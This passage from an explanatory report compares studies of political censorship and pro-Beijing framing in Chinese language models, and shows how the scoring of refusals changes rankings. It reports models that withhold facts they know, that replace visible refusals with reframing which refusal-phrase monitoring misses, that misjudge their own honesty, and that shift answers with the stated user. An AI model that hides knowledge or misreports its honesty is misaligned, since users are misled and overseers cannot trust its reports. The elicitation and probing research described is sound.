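Most other comparisons measured how far the replies agreed with Beijing. In September 2025, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models.

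In December 2025, CAISI published a similar test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, using a larger set of questions and talking points. The score is the average percentage of party talking points that a model's replies agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi scored 7% in English and minimally in Spanish and Arabic. These figures can't be compared with those from September because the questions had changed.

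The 26% is the average share of talking points that Kimi agreed with in its Chinese replies, so it can't be used to work out how many of those replies were propaganda. The model could have agreed with every talking point on about a quarter of the questions, or with about a quarter of the talking points on every question. Both would give the same average, but they would be quite different for users.

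CAISI also describes the score as a measure of censorship, which is misleading because the score measures agreement with the talking points. In its summaries of the two tests, CAISI doesn't explain how it scores a refusal. If a refusal counts as agreeing with none of the talking points, a model that refused every question would score zero and appear completely uncensored.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered cost and skills such as programming and mathematics, but included no censorship result. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's political answers therefore come from a test of older models.

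Private companies have tested newer models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test in which Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Vals AI scored the replies from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). A reply counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the Chinese government in a way that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or favours government authority on a question of values.

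This definition combines facts with opinions. An answer denying the detentions in Xinjiang and an answer supporting government restrictions on protests would both move a model's score towards +1, but only the first is factually wrong. A true statement that reflects well on the Chinese government might also count as pro-China.

A model's country of origin does not fully predict its answers. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when Vals AI asked whether China violates human rights, and described extensive documentation of the violations. Ozerov's main chart appears to list the models from most to least pro-China. The first six are Chinese, starting with DeepSeek R1, but the seventh is South Korean, and the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro comes below Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Readers can choose to count refusals as neutral, count them as fully pro-China or leave them out, which could change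 the order.

How Vals AI set up the test also affected the answers, which a single score per model does not show. Requiring a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and made the models much more likely to reason about what answer the tester expected. Chinese models usually became less pro-China when Vals AI ran them inside software for coding agents, which lets a model carry out tasks rather than just chat. Telling a model that an American company was using it generally had the same effect.

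Aleph Alpha used a different standard, sorting replies to 967 questions by whether they were balanced, repeated the party's position, evaded the question or refused to answer. Jarvis AI reports that the six Chinese models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, gave balanced replies to between 17% and 41% of the questions, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small.

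The two Western models differ by 22 percentage points, not much less than the 29 points between Claude and the best Chinese model. A balanced reply can also be wrong. If a user asks whether soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in 1989, the correct answer is yes, and giving equal weight to a denial makes the reply worse. Aleph Alpha may well have allowed for this, but the rate of balanced replies doesn't measure how many were correct.

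Mistral Small's high score does not mean that Mistral's models are reliable in every language. In *Europe, we have a problem*, the French writer Mendès France (2026) asked another of the company's models, Mistral Medium, about the camps in Xinjiang. In Chinese, the model denied that the camps existed in 69 of 70 replies, but it never did so in French or English.

The measured difference between Chinese and other models can depend on who marks the replies. Yang and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, mark all 21,708 replies for official framing, which they define as advancing the government's account of the subject. The Chinese models did this 3.2 times as often as the others by Claude's marks, and 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's. The lower ratio matched the majority view of three human experts on a sample of 200 replies. The difference was not statistically significant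 once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

The experts often disagreed about official framing. Both AI graders missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts had identified, though they were usually right about the cases they marked. The true rates are therefore probably higher than the published ones.

Yang and colleagues also adapted Pan and Xu's comparison of sensitive and less sensitive subjects. When Claude marked the replies, the Chinese models gave official framing in 18.4% of replies about sensitive images, and the other models did so in 5.9%. For less sensitive images, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the rates were 3.5% and 0.4%. The gap between the two groups was therefore wider for sensitive images. When GPT-5.5 marked the replies, this widening was about half as large and not statistically significant.

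### Questions about other countries

Chinese models sometimes recite the Chinese government's positions when the question isn't about China. In April 2026, CEIAS used OpenRouter to ask four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects from cuisine to human rights. Anthropic's model Claude scored each reply from 0 to 3 by how much it discussed China instead of the place in question. A score of 3 meant the reply hardly discussed that place and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

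When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 opened with a sentence about Australia and then described how China upholds peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". In English, 551 replies, just under a tenth of the total, scored 2 or 3, and about two-thirds of those abandoned the original question completely. On politically sensitive subjects, Kimi did this in about a third of its replies and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Both models usually gave normal answers about food, geography and education.

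The other two models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, did so much less often in English, except on questions about Taiwan. When CEIAS asked about each country's policy on Taiwan, 86% of Qwen's replies failed, the highest rate of any model, as did 42% of GLM's. Replies to questions about Taiwan itself were worse still. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

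The models inserted official rhetoric more often in Mandarin than in English. On the ten subjects that produced the most rhetoric, the share of replies scoring 2 or 3 rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. Qwen was the exception, at about 14% in both languages.

A knowledge gap is unlikely to explain these replies, because there is plenty of text about press freedom in the United States or Australia's foreign policy, and Chinese censors have little reason to remove most of it. For the same reason, questions about other countries may show the effects of post-training more clearly than questions about Tiananmen, where missing knowledge is always a possibility. But they don't show what the model would otherwise have answered, or whether the host had added its own instructions.

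CEIAS scored only the insertion of Chinese content and did not check facts. A false statement about Estonia would score 0 if it had nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked each model each question once per language. It also tested no Western models, so the study has no baseline for how often models from other countries go off topic.

Aleph Alpha's results suggest that the problem may be limited to certain subjects. The Chinese models it tested mostly gave balanced replies to general questions unrelated to China. However, Jarvis AI describes a reply from Qwen 3.6 that began with a fairly balanced account of censorship in the United States and ended by defending China's management of the internet.

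### Have newer models moved from refusing to reframing?

When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, journalists and researchers mostly reported that it would not discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen killings. A year later, Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) covered two reports that found Chinese models gave answers favourable to Beijing. The models may have changed, or the testers may have started looking for something other than refusals.

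Yang and colleagues offer the best evidence of a change, because they put the same tasks to four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that accept images:

| Model, oldest first | Refused | Official framing | Median length of replies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 characters |
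| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 characters |

They conclude that newer models have replaced refusal, which users can see, with reframing, which users may not notice. If so, people who monitor the models by searching for refusal phrases could miss much of the reframing. One such search found only 4.6% of the replies with official framing.

From the oldest model to the newest, official framing rose by 28 percentage points while refusals fell by 4.4. Most of the increase must therefore have come from questions that the oldest model would have answered without official framing, rather than from questions it would have refused.

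Better image recognition could be part of the reason. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues reduced well-known images to silhouettes. A few politically famous ones still drew official framing, but the silhouettes of a cat and a child never did. They infer that a model has to recognise the subject before it gives the official account. An older model that identifies only a man and some tanks would therefore not give that account. Its successor may recognise the event and so give the official account more often, even if the developer's political training hasn't changed.

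Longer replies may also contribute, because a reply counts as official framing even if it also contains accurate facts, and an 800-character reply has more room for an official phrase than a 200-character one. The newest model also has a different architecture. A fairer test of the four generations would use only the questions that named the subject in text and showed no image, since recognition would then matter less. Across all nine models, those questions produced much more of both behaviours, with official framing in 36.5% of replies and refusals in 25%.

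Vals AI's results partly support the idea that Chinese models have shifted from refusing questions to slanting their answers. Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse official positions instead. Colville and colleagues describe the models they tested as manipulating content rather than simply blocking it. Both findings fit the incentive created by the Chinese standard, which limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions.

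DeepSeek doesn't fit the theory. Its V4 Pro model refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions, and Ozerov also found a high refusal rate in the company's latest model. DeepSeek R1, an older model, tops Vals AI's pro-China list. If anything, DeepSeek may have moved from repeating the official line towards refusing. ChatGLM doesn't fit well either, since it refused only 10% of Pan and Xu's questions in 2023.

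Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. In *Model Audit*, an online follow-up to Waight and colleagues' study of state media, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in at least one language, about a third of its rate in Aleph Alpha's test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the same prompts. Because a single model's rate can vary this much, comparing a 2023 study with a 2026 study that used different questions can't establish a trend. The evidence suggests that Qwen's replies did change, for whatever reason, but not that Chinese models changed in general.

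### What each study counted as failure

A model can agree with Beijing and be right, as when it dates the founding of the People's Republic to 1949, or contradict Beijing and be wrong, as when it invents a prison sentence for a dissident. Only three of the studies above checked replies against facts: NewsGuard's, Pan and Xu's (in its inaccuracy rate), and Yang and colleagues' (in its information integrity test). The others mainly measured agreement with the Chinese government, so they can't establish on their own that one country's models are less truthful. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail.

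| Study | What counted as failure | Languages | Access route | Grader | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | A refusal or, separately, a reply without the key facts | Chinese, English | Programming interfaces | Keyword search for refusals; comparison with reference answers for accuracy | Refusal; factual error, including omission |
| CAISI, Kimi test | Agreement with party talking points | Chinese, English, Spanish, Arabic | – | – | Agreement |
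| Vals AI, in Ozerov | A "pro-China lean" in facts, tone or values | English, Simplified and Traditional Chinese, Russian, Spanish | – | – | Agreement, including on values |
| Aleph Alpha, in Jarvis AI | Any reply that was not balanced | – | – | Aleph Alpha's own evaluation system | Agreement, evasion and refusal |
| NewsGuard | Repeating a false claim or failing to correct it | English, Mandarin | – | – | Factual error, combined with evasion |
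| CEIAS | Content about China displacing the country in question | English, Mandarin | OpenRouter | Claude | Insertion of official positions |
| Yang and colleagues | Refusal, official framing, and missing or false facts, each marked separately | Chinese, English | Published weights | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with three human experts checking a sample | Refusal, agreement and factual error, separately |

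## How does the scoring of refusals change the ranking?

A model that refuses a question neither states the fact nor says anything false about it. A tester can count the refusal as a failure, treat it as harmless or leave the question out. This choice can reverse the ranking of two models, even if everyone agrees on what each reply contains.

Suppose a model gives *c* correct answers and *i* incorrect ones, and leaves *a* questions unanswered, out of *n* questions in total. The unanswered questions include refusals and replies of "I don't know". On a test of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 5 wrong and refuses 35. Model B gets 70 right and 25 wrong and refuses 5. Here are five common ways to score them:

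| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | c / n | 60% | 70% | B |
| Accuracy over answered questions | c / (c + i) | 92% | 74% | A |
| Share of non-correct replies that are false | i / (i + a) | 12.5% | 83% | A |
| Correct minus wrong | 100 × (c − i) / n | 55 | 45 | A |
| Combined failure rate | (i + a) / n | 40% | 30% | B |

The combined failure rate and accuracy over all questions always add up to 100%, so the failure rate adds no information. It is also easier to misread, because someone who hears that model A failed 40% of the time may think it made 40 false statements, when it made five.

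The share of non-correct replies that are false is also easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. Model B's rate is 83%, yet only 26% of its answers are wrong. A model with 98 correct answers, two wrong ones and no refusals would get 100%, the worst possible score. Testers often call this share the hallucination rate, although it counts every wrong answer, including falsehoods the model learned.

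### How much each model could know

None of these scores shows which model has learned more. If a model knows every fact it states correctly and doesn't know any fact it gets wrong, but may or may not know the facts it refuses to state, then model A knows between 60 and 95 of the facts and model B between 70 and 75. A could know up to 15 fewer facts than B, or up to 25 more.

Even these ranges may be too narrow. A model can guess correctly, so it may know fewer facts than it gets right. It can also give a wrong answer when it has learned the right one, as Casademunt and colleagues' results for Qwen3 suggest. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also points out that a grader may reject a valid answer because its wording isn't in the answer key. If wrong answers can hide knowledge too, either model might know all 100 facts.

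The same problem affects real comparisons. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models with questions built from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama gave false answers 30% of the time and Gemma 58.7%. Their equal share of correct answers doesn't show that they have equal knowledge, although the paper treats it as a sign that they do. Llama left about 31% of the questions unanswered and Gemma less than 3%, so by the reasoning above, Llama's knowledge could cover up to 70% of the subjects, but Gemma's no more than about 41%.

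### How much a wrong answer should cost

Correct minus wrong takes away one point for each wrong answer, but a tester could choose another penalty. If the penalty is *k* points per wrong answer, model A scores 60 − 5*k* and model B scores 70 − 25*k*. Model B ranks higher when *k* is below 0.5, the two tie at 0.5, and model A ranks higher above that.

Kalai and colleagues propose a way to choose the penalty. The tester decides how confident a model should be before it answers, calls that level *t*, and sets the penalty at t / (1 − t). Suppose a model has a probability *q* of being right. If it answers, the number of points it can expect is

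q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t).

"I don't know" earns zero, and answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, q, is greater than t, so a model gets the highest expected score by answering only in that case. For t = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, so the score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones. For t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and model A would score 15 while model B would score −155. The two models tie at t = 1/3.

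Accuracy over all questions encourages guessing because it sets the penalty for wrong answers at zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is more likely to end up with model B than model A.

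They also want testers to state the penalty in the question, because a model can't otherwise set the right level of caution. The example scores above assume that the two models give the same replies whatever the penalty. A model that adjusted its caution to the stated penalty could score much better.

### Pan and Xu's rates, recalculated

The treatment of refusals makes a large difference to Pan and Xu's inaccuracy rates. Pan and Xu describe these rates as percentages of "model responses", without saying whether refusals count as responses. Their supplement suggests that refusals do count, because the statistical analysis of inaccuracy has 1,885 observations, exactly 145 questions for each of 13 combinations of model and temperature. If Pan and Xu had left refusals out, any question that BaiChuan refused in all 100 conversations would have had no inaccuracy rate and would probably be missing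 from the analysis.

Assuming the denominator includes refusals, dividing each inaccuracy rate by the share of questions the model answered gives the inaccuracy rate per answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Inaccurate, as published | Inaccurate, per answer | Refused or inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2–7.1% | 6–7% | 6–7% |
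| GPT-4o | 7.8–8.0% | 8% | 8% |
| BaiChuan | 8.3% | 21% | 69% |
| ChatGLM | 8.6% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0–10.7% | 10–11% | 12% |
| Ernie Bot | 17.7% | 26% | 49–50% |
| DeepSeek | 21.5–22.6% | 34–36% | 58–59% |

BaiChuan and ChatGLM have almost the same published inaccuracy rate, and the article's text gives 8.32% for both, but BaiChuan's rate per answer is more than twice ChatGLM's. BaiChuan's published rate is also slightly lower than GPT-4's, but its rate per answer is about twice as high. DeepSeek has the highest rate of inaccurate answers, but BaiChuan fails most often when refusals count as failures.

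Rates per answer also have a weakness, because they compare the models on different questions. BaiChuan refused most often on subjects such as democratic movements, so its 21% comes disproportionately from less sensitive questions. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered.

The recalculated rates could also be too high if Pan and Xu marked some of the refusals as inaccurate, because those replies would count in both categories. Even the recalculated rates don't measure how often a model says something false, because "completely inaccurate" includes replies that merely omit the key facts.

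### What went into DeepSeek's 83%

*DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent 'Fail Rate' in NewsGuard's Chatbot Red Team* (Wang, Lin and Sadeghi, January 2025) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot tied for tenth place out of 11 when tested with prompts based on ten false claims in the news. The chatbot repeated the false claim 30% of the time, gave no answer 53% of the time and corrected the claim 17% of the time. The 83% fail rate is the sum of the first two figures, so it counts non-answers as failures.

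Ten Western chatbots had a combined failure rate of 62% on the same prompts, which NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) breaks down into 40% false claims and 22% non-answers. DeepSeek therefore repeated false claims less often than the average Western chatbot, and ranked so low because it often gave no answer. But when it answered, it was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the Western chatbots. Someone could use the same audit to argue that DeepSeek spread less misinformation than its rivals, or that its answers were less reliable.

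Press coverage made the 83% figure sound worse. *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025) correctly explains that the figure includes non-answers, but a reader who sees only the headline could easily take it as the rate of misinformation. Meyer also reports that DeepSeek claimed to have no training data from after October 2023. NewsGuard had used the prompts in an audit of news topics from December 2024, so some of the non-answers may have been accurate admissions of a knowledge gap.

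The same audit contains better evidence of political influence. On three of the ten false claims, DeepSeek gave the Chinese government's position even though the prompt had nothing to do with China. The failure rate doesn't capture this, because it depends only on whether the chatbot corrected the claim.

A combined rate can also hide a change over time. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, their non-answers fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which helped the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

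The failure rate fell from 49% to 35% by the definition used for DeepSeek. But NewsGuard (2025) announced in its press release that the average "fail rate" had doubled, this time counting only false claims. The percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones hardly changed, going from 33 to 30 points, because correct answers had also become more common.

### Refusals in a score for political lean

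Scoring a refusal is even harder when the test measures political lean rather than accuracy. On Vals AI's scale from −1 to +1, the options Ozerov gives readers for counting refusals can produce very different scores. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the questions and its other replies average +0.2. Its overall score would be 0.12 if refusals count as 0, 0.52 if they count as +1, and 0.2 if they are excluded.

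Counting refusals as 0 treats them like mixed answers, which always get 0 on this scale. Counting them as +1 treats a refusal as support for the Chinese government, even if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Excluding them scores the model only on the questions it answered. The choice probably affects the rank of DeepSeek's latest model much more than that of most other recent Chinese models, because DeepSeek's refuses far more often.

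### Benchmarks that separate wrong answers from missing ones

Some tests of general knowledge now count wrong and missing answers separately. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its main score is the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of two accuracy rates, one over all questions and one over only the questions the model answered. On this score, models A and B from the example would almost tie, at 73% and 72%.

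*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on avoiding errors. The test, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and the main score is correct answers minus wrong answers. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36 models at the time.

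By autumn 2026 the scores were much higher, but the best model still depended on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the test, lists these leaders:

| Score | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct minus wrong | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy over all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Share of non-correct replies that are false | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

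Claude Fable 5.1 got about 68% right and scored 46 on correct minus wrong, so about 22% of its replies must have been wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, and 11% of its replies that were not correct were false, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. These results are very close to those of models B and A, respectively, in the example. Both models come from American companies, so the scoring method decides which one ranks higher, not a difference between countries.

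No Chinese model was in the top three on any of the three scores. But the 2025 results suggest that a tendency to guess isn't specific to one country. Jackson and colleagues found that the Chinese model MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both did well on tests of general ability but had high hallucination rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored better than both China's Kimi K2 Thinking and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which is also American.

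These benchmarks are less suitable for measuring censorship. The grader for AA-Omniscience puts refusals, omissions and admissions of ignorance in the same category. That makes little difference when the question is about a programming language, but on a question about the Tiananmen killings, a model trained to withhold the answer would get the same score as one that admitted it didn't know. If the score is correct answers minus wrong ones, the censored model would also score higher on that question than a model that tried to answer and got it wrong.

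A high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model is censored. The American models gpt-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer between 49% and 56% of the questions on *KGHaluBench*, a test that isn't about politically restricted subjects.

### Choosing a score

The best score depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A journalist who looks for leads and checks every one loses little from a false answer, so accuracy over all questions is a reasonable guide. Someone who will act on the answer without checking it needs a score that penalizes errors heavily, such as by the nine points that correspond to 90% confidence. Accuracy over answered questions is useful to a person who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it, but a developer can raise this score by making the model refuse difficult questions.

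The hallucination rate, which is the share of non-correct replies that are false, is most useful when the model can look things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may work well with search, because it can recognise when it needs to search. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for instance, answered only 16% of their questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5.

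Researchers who want to know why a model failed should publish the number of correct answers, wrong answers, refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance for each question. Readers can then apply whatever penalty fits their purpose and compare two models on the questions that both answered. Readers can use NewsGuard's three percentages for DeepSeek to separate the combined score into its parts, but they can't tell how many of the non-answers were refusals and how many were admissions of ignorance.

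## How can one tell whether a model knows what it does not say?

A model has learned a fact if, under some condition, it states the fact correctly more often than guessing would produce, and neither the question nor a web search supplied the answer. This holds even if the model gives the right answer only once in ten attempts, or only when the question takes an unfamiliar form, because the answer must still have come from its weights. To show that a model is withholding a fact, a tester therefore needs one condition in which the model states it and another in which it doesn't.

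The easier an answer is to guess, the more correct replies a tester needs to show that a model knows it. A model whose training data never included Liu Xiaobo's name has almost no chance of producing it when asked who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, so even one or two correct replies are strong evidence. If a tester asks a yes-or-no question ten times, a model that guesses at random has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right, and a model that always says "yes" will get all ten right if the true answer is yes. Testers can detect a model that always says "yes" by also asking a version of the question whose true answer is no.

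Failure to bring a fact out is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the fact or the tester may not have found a method that works. Suppose a model states 30 facts from a list of 100 in reply to ordinary questions, and 75 under some special method. It withheld at least 45 facts in its ordinary replies and has at most 25 knowledge gaps. A better method might show that the model withheld some of those 25 too, so each test gives only a minimum for withheld facts and a maximum for knowledge gaps.

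### Facts that ordinary questions did not bring out

A March 2026 study by Casademunt and colleagues allows this calculation for five Chinese models. To find questions that such models often answer falsely, the researchers had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Tibet, Hong Kong, COVID-19, Liu Xiaobo and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Qwen3-32B answered all 960 questions five times, and another OpenAI model scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept 100 of the lowest-scoring questions, limiting the number from each subject. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

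The answer key came from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered each question 20 times. A fact entered the key if it appeared in at least three of those replies and Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it. This produced over 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about the symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen killings, the key includes candles, the image of Tank Man, and the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters put up in the square.

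Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, then answered each question ten times under each method. Gemini 3 Flash identified the refusals and scored every other reply from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. It also recorded whether the reply stated, omitted or contradicted each fact in the key. When pooling the ten replies, the researchers counted a fact as stated if more replies stated it correctly than contradicted it.

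The mildest method was to instruct the models to be truthful. Another was to place a model's own correct answers to unrelated questions before the test question. The researchers also presented questions as text to continue instead of as a chat, because the restrictions probably come from training on chats. Two other methods were training the models on general examples of honesty and directly altering their internal workings.

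| Method | Facts stated by Qwen3-32B | Facts stated by Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Training on general honesty | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Direct changes inside the model | 84.9–85.7% | 39.5–42.5% |
| Text to continue | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Unrelated correct answers first | 85.9% | 49.7% |

The most effective method differed between the two models. One variant, not shown in the table, elicited only 53.6% and 18.4% of the facts, which was worse than ordinary questions. A tester who tried only that variant could easily have concluded that the models knew much less than they did.

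The best method for each model also raised the average score of single replies, from 43 to 66 for Qwen3-32B and from 17 to 40 for the smaller model. GPT-4.1-mini, which had supplied the key, scored 94.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested three much larger models, using the two most effective methods that don't require access to a model's weights. The last column below, calculated from their published figures, gives the minimum share of the facts missing from a model's ordinary replies that the model had learned, assuming that it did not guess them.

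| Model | Stated in ordinary replies | Stated under the best method | Missing facts that the model had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | At least 89% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | At least 86% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | At least 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 73.2% | At least 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% | At least 55% |

DeepSeek's replies to ordinary questions left out 73.9% of the facts. The best method recovered at least 65.9 percentage points of that, so knowledge gaps can account for at most 8% of the facts. Someone who saw only the ordinary replies might have guessed that DeepSeek did not know roughly three-quarters of them.

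### How far the figures can be trusted

The methods did not supply the missing facts. None of the added examples or training data concerned the sensitive subjects, and the unrelated answers came from the model under test. The honesty training usually worked better with examples written by the censored models than with examples written by Western models, so the facts can't have come from a Western model through the training examples.

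Guessing is a more serious concern, because the text-continuation method included a hint that a critical answer should follow an official one. A model could then guess that Chinese policy had restricted the Uyghur language and religion, even if it had learned nothing about either, though it would be much less likely to guess the Goddess of Democracy. Putting unrelated answers first gave no such hint and recovered about as many facts from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen3-32B, so guessing is probably not the main explanation. A tester could measure guessing by asking about invented events in the same way and counting how often the model confirms them.

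Some facts may also be missing only because the replies were short. Even GPT-4.1-mini stated 82% of its own facts in an average reply, and the text-continuation method produced especially long replies. Contradictions are better evidence of withholding, because brevity doesn't make a model contradict a fact. The share of DeepSeek's replies that contradicted at least one fact fell from 38% to 6% under the text-continuation method, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 4%.

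The percentages don't apply to political questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to get wrong. They also gave refusals a middling score, which made them more likely to pick questions the model answered falsely than questions it always refused. The study therefore provides little evidence about what these models know on the subjects they most consistently refuse to discuss.

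The answer key is American too, because it contains only claims that one American model generated and another confirmed. A Chinese model would get no credit for a true fact that both of them missed, and it would gain points for repeating an error they shared. These flaws are a bigger problem when the key is used to show that a model's answers are true than when it is used to show what the model has learned.

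No method removed all the false replies. Even with the method that produced the fewest, 17% of Qwen3-32B's replies contradicted a fact in the key. Those replies could be fabrications, learned falsehoods or remaining effects of political training, and the test can't distinguish between the three.

### Whether a model can recognise its own false replies

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the two Qwen3 models to judge their own replies to ordinary questions. When the researchers presented the replies as another model's work, Qwen3-32B marked 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones as false. GPT-4.1-mini, judging the same replies, marked 90% and 6% as false. The smaller Qwen model marked 96% of its untruthful replies as false, but also 29% of its truthful ones.

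The models did worse when the researchers asked directly whether their last reply had been inaccurate. The smaller one said it had been inaccurate more often after truthful replies (52%) than after untruthful ones (21%). A model's own account of whether it was honest is therefore poor evidence, even if the same model can judge the reply well when it appears to come from elsewhere.

Marking a reply as false takes less knowledge than correcting it. A model might reject a statement about Xinjiang because it resembles official propaganda, without having learned what happened there. The test also left out replies whose truthfulness was ambiguous by the researchers' measures, and including them would probably have lowered every judge's accuracy.

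Asking a model the same question several times is another way to tell ignorance from error. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues are what one would expect from guessing. A model should mostly repeat its answer if it has learned a false date or if its post-training rewarded a particular official answer. Consistency can therefore help to rule out guessing, but it can't separate a learned falsehood from censorship. If the model sometimes gives the official answer and sometimes a specific true one, withholding is the more likely explanation.

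Attempts can differ by as little as one sentence about who is using the model, as in Ozerov's test. But his scores could shift because the tone or opinion changed, even if both replies gave the same facts.

### What the written reasoning reveals

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning sometimes reveals knowledge missing from the answer, without any special method. If the model states a specific, correct fact in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer, it has very probably learned the fact and withheld it.

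Qiu and colleagues looked for such gaps in DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025. They took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, which preserves articles censored in China, and used DeepSeek's programming interface to ask the model, in Mandarin, to comment on each. Twelve topics produced only an error message or a blank. In the 72 cases mentioned earlier, the answer contained none of the question's keywords.

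These failures were most common on legal institutions, politics and history. Qiu and colleagues found none on environmental or technological topics, and none on 20 control topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. This pattern is good evidence that something in the model or the service steers answers away from politically sensitive subjects. The pattern doesn't show what the model had learned, since the keywords came from the questions.

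In a second comparison, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer the reasoning should have led to. On topics about specific events, words such as "transparency" and "fact" often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's actual answer. The researchers interpret this as suppression of factual and critical language.

Part of the difference may have arisen because the two models were doing different tasks. The words most often missing from R1's answers also included "review", "dimension", "suggestion" and "improve", which one might expect if V3 was commenting on the reasoning as a piece of writing. The researchers also ran R1 at a setting that makes its replies vary a good deal, so a second answer from R1 would have differed from the first too. A better test would list the specific facts in the reasoning, check them and count how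 many appear in the answer.

A model may know a fact that appears in neither its answer nor its reasoning, because post-training can shape both. In Casademunt and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B scored 42 for accuracy when it reasoned before answering and 43 when it didn't. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that set out guidelines for its answer to a question about China. Such guidelines suggest that the developer trained the model to answer in a particular way, but they don't show which facts the model would otherwise have given.

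### Tests that look inside the model

Researchers with a model's weights can record its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. A *probe* is a small statistical program that learns to sort these numbers into two groups, such as those that accompany honest and dishonest statements. If a probe can detect when a model is writing something false, the model must contain some information that distinguishes the false reply from a true one.

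Casademunt and colleagues trained their probes on 306 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same statement, but one began with an instruction to be accurate and the other with an instruction to be inaccurate. None of this taught the probe anything about Chinese politics. When the researchers applied the probes to the political replies, these were the results:

| Model | Untruthful replies flagged | Truthful replies wrongly flagged |
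|---|---|---|
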